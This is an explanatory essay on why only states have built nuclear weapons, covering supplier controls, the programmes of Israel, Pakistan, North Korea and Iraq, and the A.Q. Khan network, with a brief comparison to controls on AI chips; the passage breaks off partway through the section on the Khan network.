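# Why states but no non-state groups have built nuclear weapons, and whether limits on AI inputs would divide actors the same way

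## The nuclear record and the controls on supply

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states and groups that lacked them. Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945. No non-state group, meaning an armed or clandestine organisation that acts without a government's authority, is known to have built one. Scholars disagree about why only states have built them. That disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because governments restrict sales of the advanced chips on which developers build AI models, and some researchers compare those chips to uranium. Whether a shortage of chips would stop the same actors depends on what stopped them from building nuclear weapons.

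### Who has built the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Governments publish less about their arsenals than they used to, so the estimate is based largely on what observers can see of each state's forces and how much weapons material it has probably produced. A tenth state, South Africa, secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the main non-proliferation treaty in 1991.

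No non-state group is known to have made fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon), held enough of it for a bomb, or built a bomb. Some groups have tried. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities*, an undated backgrounder written after 2001, reports that al-Qaeda agents repeatedly tried and failed to buy highly enriched uranium in Africa, Europe and Russia in the mid-1990s. Osama bin Laden announced in November 2001 that he had a nuclear weapon, but US intelligence officials dismissed the claim. This record cannot rule out that a group has a hidden stock of uranium. But no group has set off a bomb, which could not have gone unnoticed.

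Being a state was not enough either. Iraq had ample money, infrastructure and a dedicated research team, but it still had no bomb when United Nations inspectors dismantled its programme in 1991. The Council on Foreign Relations says it was then probably within three years of having enough highly enriched uranium for one. Sweden, Taiwan and Libya all worked towards nuclear weapons at some stage and gave up. An explanation of the record therefore has to account for the differences between these states and the ones that succeeded, as well as the differences between states and groups. An explanation based only on what terrorists lack would have trouble explaining why Iraq had no bomb.

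### Fissile material and how states get it

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear industries, classes uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as low enriched and uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA 2022).

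Plutonium is very rare in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays mixed into the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. A state that wants to make its own fissile material therefore needs either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

All of these installations have civil uses, which makes them difficult to control. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, so a country with a nuclear industry has a legitimate reason to want enrichment technology, but the same technology can enrich uranium much further, for use in weapons. Every reactor that burns uranium fuel also produces some plutonium, which some countries separate to reuse as fuel. A supplier who exports a reactor is therefore exporting part of a weapons capability, whatever the buyer intends at the time, and the buyer can change its mind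 later. Inspectors cannot tell from the equipment alone whether a country will use it for weapons, but they can keep account of the nuclear material.

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity for that accounting. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

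Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity is a planning figure, though people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA uses it to decide how often to inspect, so that nobody can divert that much material between visits. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore calls chronically short, so the choice has become a political matter among its member states. Moore argues that if a bomb needs less than the official figure, the inspection system has a gap. A theft or seizure of less than one significant quantity may therefore still be dangerous, though even a larger amount is far from being a weapon.

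### The controls on supply, in order of date

The IAEA's Statute, which took effect in July 1957, gave the agency the job of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and the sometimes conflicting job of ensuring that its help did not further any military purpose. To do the second, the agency uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. In the early years, safeguards covered only the items a state had agreed to place under them, such as one reactor or one consignment of fuel, and not a plant the state had built by itself. Such item-by-item agreements are still in use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists them for India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

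The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), open for signature from July 1968 and in force from March 1970, went much further. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or help any other state make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire the weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, known as comprehensive or full-scope safeguards. The five have only voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA may inspect civil facilities that they offer. In exchange for these unequal terms, every member keeps the right to civil nuclear technology and undertakes, as do the five, to negotiate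 in good faith towards disarmament.

The treaty binds only those who join. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving.

Article III.2 of the NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. The drafters did not define the quoted phrase. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, 15 supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on its meaning. They produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards, which the IAEA circulated in September 1974. The buyer must promise not to use the material in explosives, accept safeguards on it, and pass it on only to states that also accept them. The committee's decisions are not legally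 binding, and each member (there are 39 today, by the committee's count) applies them through its own export law. The safeguards are tied to the exported items, so a buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of everything else.

Before the list appeared, India had shown that supply for peaceful purposes could lead to a bomb. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. As Reitmann (2025) recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, seven major suppliers began meeting in London the next year, and their meetings grew into the body of that name (NSG). The Zangger Committee admitted only NPT members, whereas the new group was meant to bring in suppliers outside the treaty, above all France. To secure French participation, the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, promised his French counterpart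 that the group would act only by consensus, according to declassified records published by the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington. France opposed making sales conditional on full-scope safeguards, which open a buyer's whole nuclear industry to inspection, because they belonged to a treaty it had refused to sign. In 1975 the suppliers settled on a call for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology. By 1978 they had a list of goods that they would sell only under safeguards, with special conditions for enrichment and reprocessing, but as a group they did not yet require full-scope safeguards.

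Supplier states agreed to control exports of dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted comprehensive safeguards, but after its defeat inspectors uncovered a clandestine weapons programme that had relied on imports of these goods. Exporters had been watching for nuclear equipment while Iraq bought industrial equipment, and the IAEA had been checking mainly the material and sites that governments declared to it.

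At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition for nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. They also adopted a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, covering 67 categories by the count in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. For these goods, the exporting government judges whether the item suits the stated use, whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchases, and whether the recipient country can stop the goods from being sent on elsewhere. The safeguards condition is also weaker, extending only to the facility for which the buyer wants the goods, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 1994 the members added a principle that they would license a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation,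 whether or not the recipient belonged to the NPT. The group's own timeline, *The History of the NSG*, lists a further rule in 2004 that lets governments also stop unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive.

The IAEA changed its practice over the same years. Until 1992 a state had to report a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Since then the agency has asked for notice as soon as the state decides to build. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places so they can check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The protocol applies only to states that have agreed to it.

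These controls depend on governments' willingness to apply them. The NSG now has 48 member governments, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member runs its own licensing system, and nobody checks whether it follows the rules. Members tell one another which exports they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next country, but Reitmann reports that they now share less of this information because relations between some of them have worsened. Members have also bent the rules to make sales they wanted. Russia supplied India, and China supplied Pakistan, under exceptions that other members thought did not apply. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the group exempted India from the full-scope condition, even though an Indian test had led to the group's creation. Developing countries complain that the guidelines keep civil technology from them, but the evidence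 for this is thin. Reitmann points out that export controls of every kind covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022 and led to the refusal of 0.04 per cent.

### Protection against theft

These controls were designed with governments in mind. A safeguards agreement is a contract with a state, and inspectors look for cheating by that state. They may discover a theft at their next count of the material, but they are not responsible for guarding it. Some controls also hinder non-state groups. NSG members require physical protection for the nuclear material they export, and since 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to maintain effective export controls, which make it harder for a group to buy through a front company.

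The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on theft, took effect in February 1987. It requires states to protect civil nuclear material during transport and to make its theft a crime. According to the IAEA, an amendment that took effect in May 2016 extended the duty of protection to material in domestic use and storage and to nuclear facilities themselves. For most of the nuclear age, then, each country largely decided for itself how to protect the material it stored. Fewer states have accepted the wider duty. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 136 parties, compared with 164 in the agency's entry for the original convention. Both texts apply to material in peaceful use, so they do not cover the stocks in weapons programmes.

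### Chokepoints, and the inputs of AI

A chokepoint is an input that an actor needs, cannot easily replace and can get from only a few controllable sources, so the same input can be a chokepoint for some actors and not others. Fissile material fits the definition well for a group that would have to buy or steal it, because no nuclear weapon works without it and governments own or license nearly all of it. It fits less well for a state with territory and engineers, which can set out to make the material itself. The state would then need equipment and know-how from abroad, some of which many firms sell for other purposes.

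In AI, the candidate for a similar limit is compute, the computing capacity that advanced chips supply. Developers first use compute for training, which produces a model from large amounts of data. The finished model is a file of numbers called the weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the model is called inference. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, although a company that serves millions of users needs a great many. A model is called open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the weights.

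*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for control at the chips because they are physical objects, a few companies dominate key steps in their production, and a seller can refuse to supply them. It notes that data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to share and hard to take back. An appendix compares chips with uranium, but the analogy fits the means of production better than the product. If a state has made 25 kg of highly enriched uranium and gives some away, it has less, whereas a developer who gives away a model's weights still has them.

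## How Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and Iraq pursued the bomb

All four governments looked abroad for help because they could not at first make the fissile material they wanted. They faced different controls because they started at different times. Israel bought its reactor in the 1950s, before the NPT existed. Pakistan began buying enrichment equipment in 1975, while the main suppliers were still working out what to restrict. North Korea and Iraq both worked on weapons while they were NPT members. Supplier controls, the rules exporting states use to license or refuse nuclear sales, stopped none of the four outright, but they closed one of Pakistan's two routes to the bomb for about twenty years. Only Iraq failed to build a bomb, and it was still trying when a war ended its programme.

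### Israel

In the mid-1950s Israel had able physicists but no reactor that could make much plutonium and no reprocessing plant to separate it. Under agreements reached in 1957, French companies built a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and helped Israel build a reprocessing plant at the same site. The reactor needed heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so no enrichment plant is required. Norway sold Israel about 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959.

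Both suppliers asked for a promise of peaceful use, and neither did much to check that Israel kept it. France did not insist on IAEA safeguards. Norway had the right to inspect the heavy water but did so once, in 1961, before the reactor was running.

No treaty forbade these sales, and the first common list of controlled exports was still 15 years away. France also had reasons to help, since it was building its own bomb and had fought alongside Israel against Egypt in 1956. By 1960 President Charles de Gaulle wanted to end the collaboration, but the two governments reached a compromise that let the French companies finish their work.

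American pressure was the closest thing to a control on Israel's program. American scientists visited Dimona several times between 1961 and 1969 and found no proof of weapons work. According to historians who have pieced the deal together from declassified records, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in 1969 that the United States would stop pressing Israel about Dimona, and Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one.

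Most historians think Israel had a usable device by the war of June 1967, about ten years after the French agreements. Israel has never published the cost. Its leaders were not united behind the project. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a scholarly debate about Jacques Hymans's book on nuclear weapons projects, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann accepts Hymans's finding that officials and scientists in Israel, France and India kept the work going while political leaders still had doubts.

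Israel's success is weak evidence about whether a determined state can evade supplier controls, because hardly any existed at the time. It is better evidence of how much a willing supplier helps, since Israel, a small country with good scientists, obtained in one package what Pakistan and Iraq later spent years trying to assemble from separate purchases.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started its weapons effort in 1972, after the country lost a war to India. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the effort more urgent. Pakistan had one small power reactor, which Canada had supplied under safeguards, and no way to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The French government approved the sale in 1976, with safeguards attached, but backed out in 1978 under American pressure.

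The cancellation had the clearest effect of anything suppliers did about these four programmes. Pakistan had no unsafeguarded plutonium-producing reactor of its own until about 1998. But it had been working on enrichment since the mid-1970s, and nobody could cancel that in the same way, because Pakistan had the designs and was buying parts rather than a whole plant.

Pakistan's centrifuge designs came from the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in May 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations in fast-spinning machines called gas centrifuges. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, describes how easily he gained access to the technology. Within a week, his employers let him visit an enrichment plant that he had no clearance to enter. He wrote to Bhutto in September 1974 to offer his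 services. Later that year his hosts asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

Pakistan had started buying from Urenco's suppliers four months before Khan left the Netherlands. The Zangger Committee's trigger list was less than a year old, and governments did not adopt common rules for dual-use goods for another 17 years. A government that wanted centrifuge parts could therefore approach European firms for many of them as an ordinary customer, and Khan knew which firms to ask.

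Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he took the job, because he kept asking about matters outside his own work, and in October 1975 he was moved away from enrichment. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. The prosecutor did not try again, since nobody could serve a summons on Khan inside Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there. A thief working for a clandestine group would have had this protection only if a government chose to shelter him.

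After returning to Pakistan, Khan joined the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and quarrelled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him a separate laboratory with full control over enrichment. The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The commission kept competing with Khan and developed the actual weapons. Khan also acquired blueprints of a Chinese bomb in the early 1980s, so Pakistan had outside help with weapon design as well as enrichment.

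The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979, after its intelligence services learned of Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Laufer judges that Pakistan's new strategic importance ensured it would face no meaningful sanctions, a policy that became firmer after Ronald Reagan won the presidency. Pakistan first tested openly in May 1998, with six explosions in response to India's five.

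Pakistan's programme took about 13 years to produce enough material for a bomb and 26 years to reach a test. The first figure is the better measure of difficulty, because the timing of the tests depended on India. Pakistan has not published what it spent.

Supplier controls delayed Pakistan's plutonium work and left the country relying on enrichment. Their effect on enrichment is harder to judge, because nobody knows how fast Pakistan would have moved without them. Tighter controls may have raised prices and wasted time. But by the mid-1980s Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed and preparing to sell the surplus abroad, which suggests that a shortage of parts was no longer holding the programme back.

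### North Korea

North Korea depended less on imports than the other three. The Soviet Union trained its scientists and supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea then built a larger reactor at Yongbyon, which has run since 1986 on natural uranium from the country's own mines. It also built a reprocessing plant there. Supplier controls had little effect on the plutonium programme because it bought so little abroad.

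The treaty had more effect, for a time. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

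Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), cites the years from 1994 to 2000 as evidence that engagement restrains such states better than isolation. The freeze did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon, but during the same years North Korea probably began to acquire the means to enrich uranium, with Khan as the suspected source. Laufer dates the first transfers to about 1997, though he calls that date highly uncertain, and reports that North Korea may have bartered missiles for the enrichment technology.

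The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted the reactor. Members may leave the treaty on three months' notice if they declare that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk. North Korea could therefore still claim a legal way out after about 17 years in the treaty, when it already had plutonium. It first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, 20 years after the reactor started.

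Supplier countries intercepted some of what North Korea wanted for enrichment. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was carrying aluminium tubing to North Korea, apparently for centrifuges. The loss may have slowed the work, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon that was larger and more modern than they had expected.

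It has expanded since. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that North Korea had "a few dozen warheads", according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. He also reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembles an enrichment plant, and said the agency had seen no evidence of Russian technology in the weapons programme. Analysts cited that month in *Βόρεια Κορέα*, by the Greek outlet LiFO, estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads but doubted whether it could fit them to intercontinental missiles. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has warned that the North may be producing material for 10 to 20 weapons a year. At that rate, it could produce enough for another 50 in two and a half to five years.

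Later IAEA reports also indicate that North Korea's program is growing. CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion* (2026) reports that by September the agency had identified an additional enrichment facility at Yongbyon. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that in November Grossi said North Korea had also built an extension to its original enrichment plant there. All these figures are inferences, because North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors for the last time in 2009 and analysts have since had to work largely from satellite images. They can see buildings grow but cannot measure the uranium inside, so the program's growth is much better established than the number of warheads.

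Supplier controls probably delayed North Korea's uranium enrichment but had little effect on its plutonium production. The cost of the weapons programme is unknown, but the government kept paying for it through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and through years of UN sanctions after 2006.

### Iraq

Iraq had more of the obvious advantages than Pakistan or North Korea. It had oil money, it belonged to the NPT, and foreign governments were willing to sell it civil nuclear technology. In the 1970s France agreed to build it a large research reactor, Osirak, under safeguards. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it started up.

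*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes that the bombing of the Osirak reactor had more mixed results than its defenders claim when they argue that it kept a bomb from Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. The bombing closed off plutonium and pushed Iraq to enrich uranium in secret, a slower and more difficult route. But it also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. In Braut-Hegghammer's account for the Belfer Center, Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills that it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium and free of safeguards. Making plutonium at Osirak would have been risky, since discovery would probably have led France to stop supplying fuel.

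Iraq spent heavily on the attempt, but estimates of the total vary tenfold. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book, gives a figure of one billion dollars. Garry Dillon, who led the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, wrote in a collection published by the Carnegie Endowment that estimates ran up to five billion. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports later estimates of twice that. The figures may differ partly because they include different things, since a secret programme shares buildings, staff and imports with ordinary industry. The Council's article also cites David Kay, who led some of the early inspections and told the US Senate in 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved on the nuclear side.

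Safeguards missed nearly all of this. Dillon estimated that the IAEA spent about ten person-days a year inspecting Iraq in the 1980s, at a total cost of at most $1 million over the decade. On his figures, Iraq may have spent 5,000 times as much on the programme as the agency spent on inspections. But more inspection days would probably not have exposed the programme, because the weapons work was not at the sites Iraq had declared.

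For the first six years Iraq concentrated on an electromagnetic method of enrichment. In May 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, took over. Hibbs, drawing on Hymans's account, writes that Kamel abruptly switched the effort to centrifuges and set the scientists deadlines they could not meet. To make up lost time he relied on black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a crash programme to build a bomb from IAEA-safeguarded, highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors. A coalition led by the United States attacked in January 1991, before Iraq had got far. By the end of the war the centrifuges had produced no stock of enriched uranium.

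In September 1991, inspectors found a large cache of documents on Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraqi officials took the documents back by force, held them for about six hours and removed some, but the rest still gave a comprehensive view of the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The IAEA found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in producing a nuclear weapon, according to Dillon's *L'AIEA en Iraq* (2002). According to an IAEA report to the Security Council, the agency saw no sign as of October 1997 that Iraq could still make weapons material in any significant amount.

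Fouad El-Khatib, writing on Iraqi purchasing in the Carnegie Endowment collection, argues that the embargoes of the 1980s and 1990s slowed Iraq's acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but also pushed the country to develop its own capacity, usually with cruder and less reliable technology. Even the UN sanctions that followed the invasion of Kuwait, which were far stricter than any ordinary export control, did not end the trade. Between 1993 and 1998, Iraq secretly negotiated with more than 500 companies in over 40 countries for industrial and military goods. Many of these deals fell through, but some led to deliveries.

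### What Iraq's money did not buy

Money and political will are not enough to build a bomb. Iraq's wealthy government tried for ten years and failed, and two scholars have used its case to explain why. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans starts from the puzzle that at least half the weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, even though nuclear knowledge has spread. By his count, as set out by McAllister and colleagues, all seven states that tried before 1970 succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried later, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded when he wrote, and they needed 17 years on average.

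Hymans blames management, arguing that scientists and engineers work well when they have ample resources, control their own work and believe in the project. States with strong, rule-bound institutions usually give them this independence. Leaders interfere in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where the ruler runs the government much like personal property. His central example is Kamel's takeover. He contrasts this with China, which tested a device in 1964 after General Nie Rongzhen had shielded the bomb project from political interference. In The Diplomat (2012), Hymans accepted that export controls and inspections had had some effect in recent years, but he held that the main cause of the slowdown lay inside the states.

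Hymans's dividing line, 1970, is also the year the NPT took effect. Over the following decades, supplier controls spread, and the states trying to build a bomb were on the whole poorer and less industrial than those that had tried earlier. The slowdown after 1970 could therefore be due mainly to management, controls or industrial weakness. In the debate published by McAllister and colleagues, Fuhrmann similarly accepts from Hymans's case studies that management matters, but objects that they cannot show how much it matters compared with other causes. Some of the failures also had little to do with management. South Korea, for example, gave up its project in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, its main ally.

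Fuhrmann also points to successful projects that fit the theory poorly. The Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial by Hymans's standards, yet it ran the second fastest project in history. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people or circumstances can overcome, as Nie did in China. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it lets him attribute any success in a badly run state to a capable manager. Hymans also admits that the index of government capacity he uses to compare countries is very crude.

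Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, challenges Hymans's account of Iraq. Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they had little to show for it. Kampani attributes this partly to Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist in charge, who insisted on his own technical approach over a proven one and kept his teams from sharing information. Kampani also thinks Hymans neglects Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry. His strongest point is that the same government managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. If meddling by the ruler were enough to ruin a complex weapons project, those projects should have failed too. Their success suggests that making fissile material was harder and left less room for bad management.

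Braut-Hegghammer, comparing Iraq with Libya, instead emphasises leaders' priorities and state institutions. Asmussen's review of *Unclear Physics*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2016 book on the two programmes, notes that both were well financed and received international assistance, including from the IAEA. Presenting the book at the Vienna research centre VCDNP in 2017, Braut-Hegghammer argued that neither leader made the bomb his top priority and that both had weakened the institutions they needed to build it. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, explains that Saddam had fragmented the Iraqi state to keep power for himself, which made the programme difficult for him to oversee and very burdensome to micromanage.

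Her explanation and Kampani's complement each other. A ruler without technical training cannot tell whether his scientists are making progress, and secrecy removes the outside experts who could tell him. In Iraq this problem existed both when Saddam kept his distance and when Kamel interfered, and more money would not have solved it.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree more sharply about how close Iraq came. Hymans emphasises that the centrifuge effort had produced nothing by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability despite "gross inefficiencies", and she told the Vienna seminar that it could have succeeded during the 1990s had Saddam not invaded Kuwait. Hymans is looking at output and Braut-Hegghammer at the skills and equipment Iraq had built up, so both can be right about 1991. Her claim about the following years is necessarily speculative,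 but Pakistan and North Korea give it some support, because both got the bomb despite scoring low on Hymans's index.

Bhutto's decision in 1976 to give Khan his own laboratory also fits Hymans's advice to leave the experts alone, at least on enrichment. North Korea fits the theory less well. In 2013 Kampani called its efforts to build reliable warheads hugely unsuccessful, and Hymans agreed that there was room for scepticism about how soon either North Korea or Pakistan would enlarge its arsenal. The IAEA's reports from 2026 show that this view of North Korea is out of date. Poor institutions seem to have delayed these states by years but not stopped them from getting the bomb, provided that the government survived and kept funding the work.

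How much supplier controls can achieve may also depend on how well a programme is managed. Hymans claims that well-run projects gain a great deal from foreign help, while badly run ones gain far less and may even be harmed by it. His example is Yugoslavia, where international cooperation made it easier for the best nuclear scientists to emigrate. If he is right, refusing to supply a badly run programme makes less difference than refusing to supply a well-run one. Fuhrmann doubts that Yugoslavia was typical. He thinks Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more foreign training, and his own research links civil nuclear assistance to proliferation. Hymans cites a statistical study by Alexander Montgomery as support, but he and Fuhrmann agree that the question needs more cases. The four programmes here cannot settle it, partly because Israel and Iraq bought under very different controls.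 Israel gained enormously from French help, while Kamel's foreign purchases for Iraq attracted attention without yielding a stock of enriched uranium.

### What the four governments had in common

All four governments controlled territory where they could build large installations and decide who entered. A reactor is hard to hide, and American intelligence found both Dimona and Kahuta, but discovery did not shut down either site. The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was the exception among the four, and Iraq responded by building in secret elsewhere. No clandestine group is known to have held territory where it could run an enrichment plant or a reactor for years, secretly or openly.

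These states also had time. Israel needed about ten years, Pakistan about 13 to make its first bomb's worth of material, and North Korea 20 from the start of its reactor to its first test. Iraq's covert programme was still unfinished after ten years. These programmes outlasted individual leaders. Pakistan's army overthrew Bhutto in 1977 and executed him in 1979, but the generals continued enrichment. When North Korea's ruler, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, his son took over both the state and the programme.

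A government can continue a weapons programme despite failures over such long periods. Pakistan lost its French plant and paid for two rival organisations. Iraq lost a reactor, spent six years on one method of enrichment and then changed to another. North Korea's first test produced a much smaller explosion than it had told China to expect, and it tested again in 2009. These governments still had tax or oil revenue after each setback, and their staff had no other employer for this kind of work. A group funded by donations or crime and hunted by the police would find it much harder to pay thousands of people through a decade without results.

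Each state had a different form of diplomatic cover. Israel came to an understanding with Washington. Pakistan placed an early order for enrichment equipment through a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, and it became too useful to punish. Iraq's membership of the NPT gave it an accepted reason to buy reactors and train nuclear engineers, while North Korea bargained over its membership for a decade before it left. Other governments may dislike what a state is doing, but they still want its help in a war or its signature on an agreement, and they fear the consequences of attacking it.

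A weapons programme can also lose its state backing. Iraq had land, money, staff and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After its defeat, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and sent inspectors to make sure it did. Within a few years, the inspectors had destroyed or removed the main parts of what Iraq had spent a decade building.

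## The A.Q. Khan network and its customers

Khan's laboratory enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, and the suppliers who had equipped it could also equip other buyers. From the late 1980s, Khan and a circle of engineers and traders sold centrifuges, parts and documents to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran and North Korea later ran their own enrichment plants, but Libya, which ordered far more than either of them, never got a plant to work.

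### From buying to selling

Khan's network changed gradually from importer to exporter. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), attribute the change to several motives. Khan wanted money, and his foreign partners wanted more orders. He also felt solidarity with other Muslim countries and resented Western controls on nuclear technology. Articles he published in technical journals in the late 1980s may have served as advertising.

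By 2003 the network had leaders in Pakistan, Switzerland, Britain, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia. Investigators identified Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, as the chief organiser, who also handled the money. The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco also took part. Swiss authorities alleged that the family helped set up and run a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts.

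Others came in through ordinary business contacts. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004) describes the case of Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa. Wisser told police that Tahir had approached him at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, when Wisser was going through a costly divorce. He was to receive $1 million for finding a firm to make some pipework. Wisser said he had thought the equipment was for a water purification plant, which a magistrate found hard to believe. Johan Meyer, the factory owner he brought in, admitted knowing it was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer did not know the plant was for Libya. The owners of the Malaysian factory seem to have known even less.

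Iran was the first major customer. It received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s, then about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, some retired from Pakistan's own programme. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that those 500 could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of material a year. Iran did much of the later work itself. By 2023 it had developed at least ten centrifuge models, according to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (RUSI, 2023).

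North Korea bought less, and outsiders know less about what it bought. Salisbury puts the delivery at about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment, around 2000. Albright and Hinderstein report that it also received designs and lists of possible suppliers. When the scandal broke, the Pakistani and North Korean governments both denied any transfer. If the reports are right, North Korea worked from a few samples to build the plant it showed American visitors in 2010, which appeared to have around 2,000 machines running.

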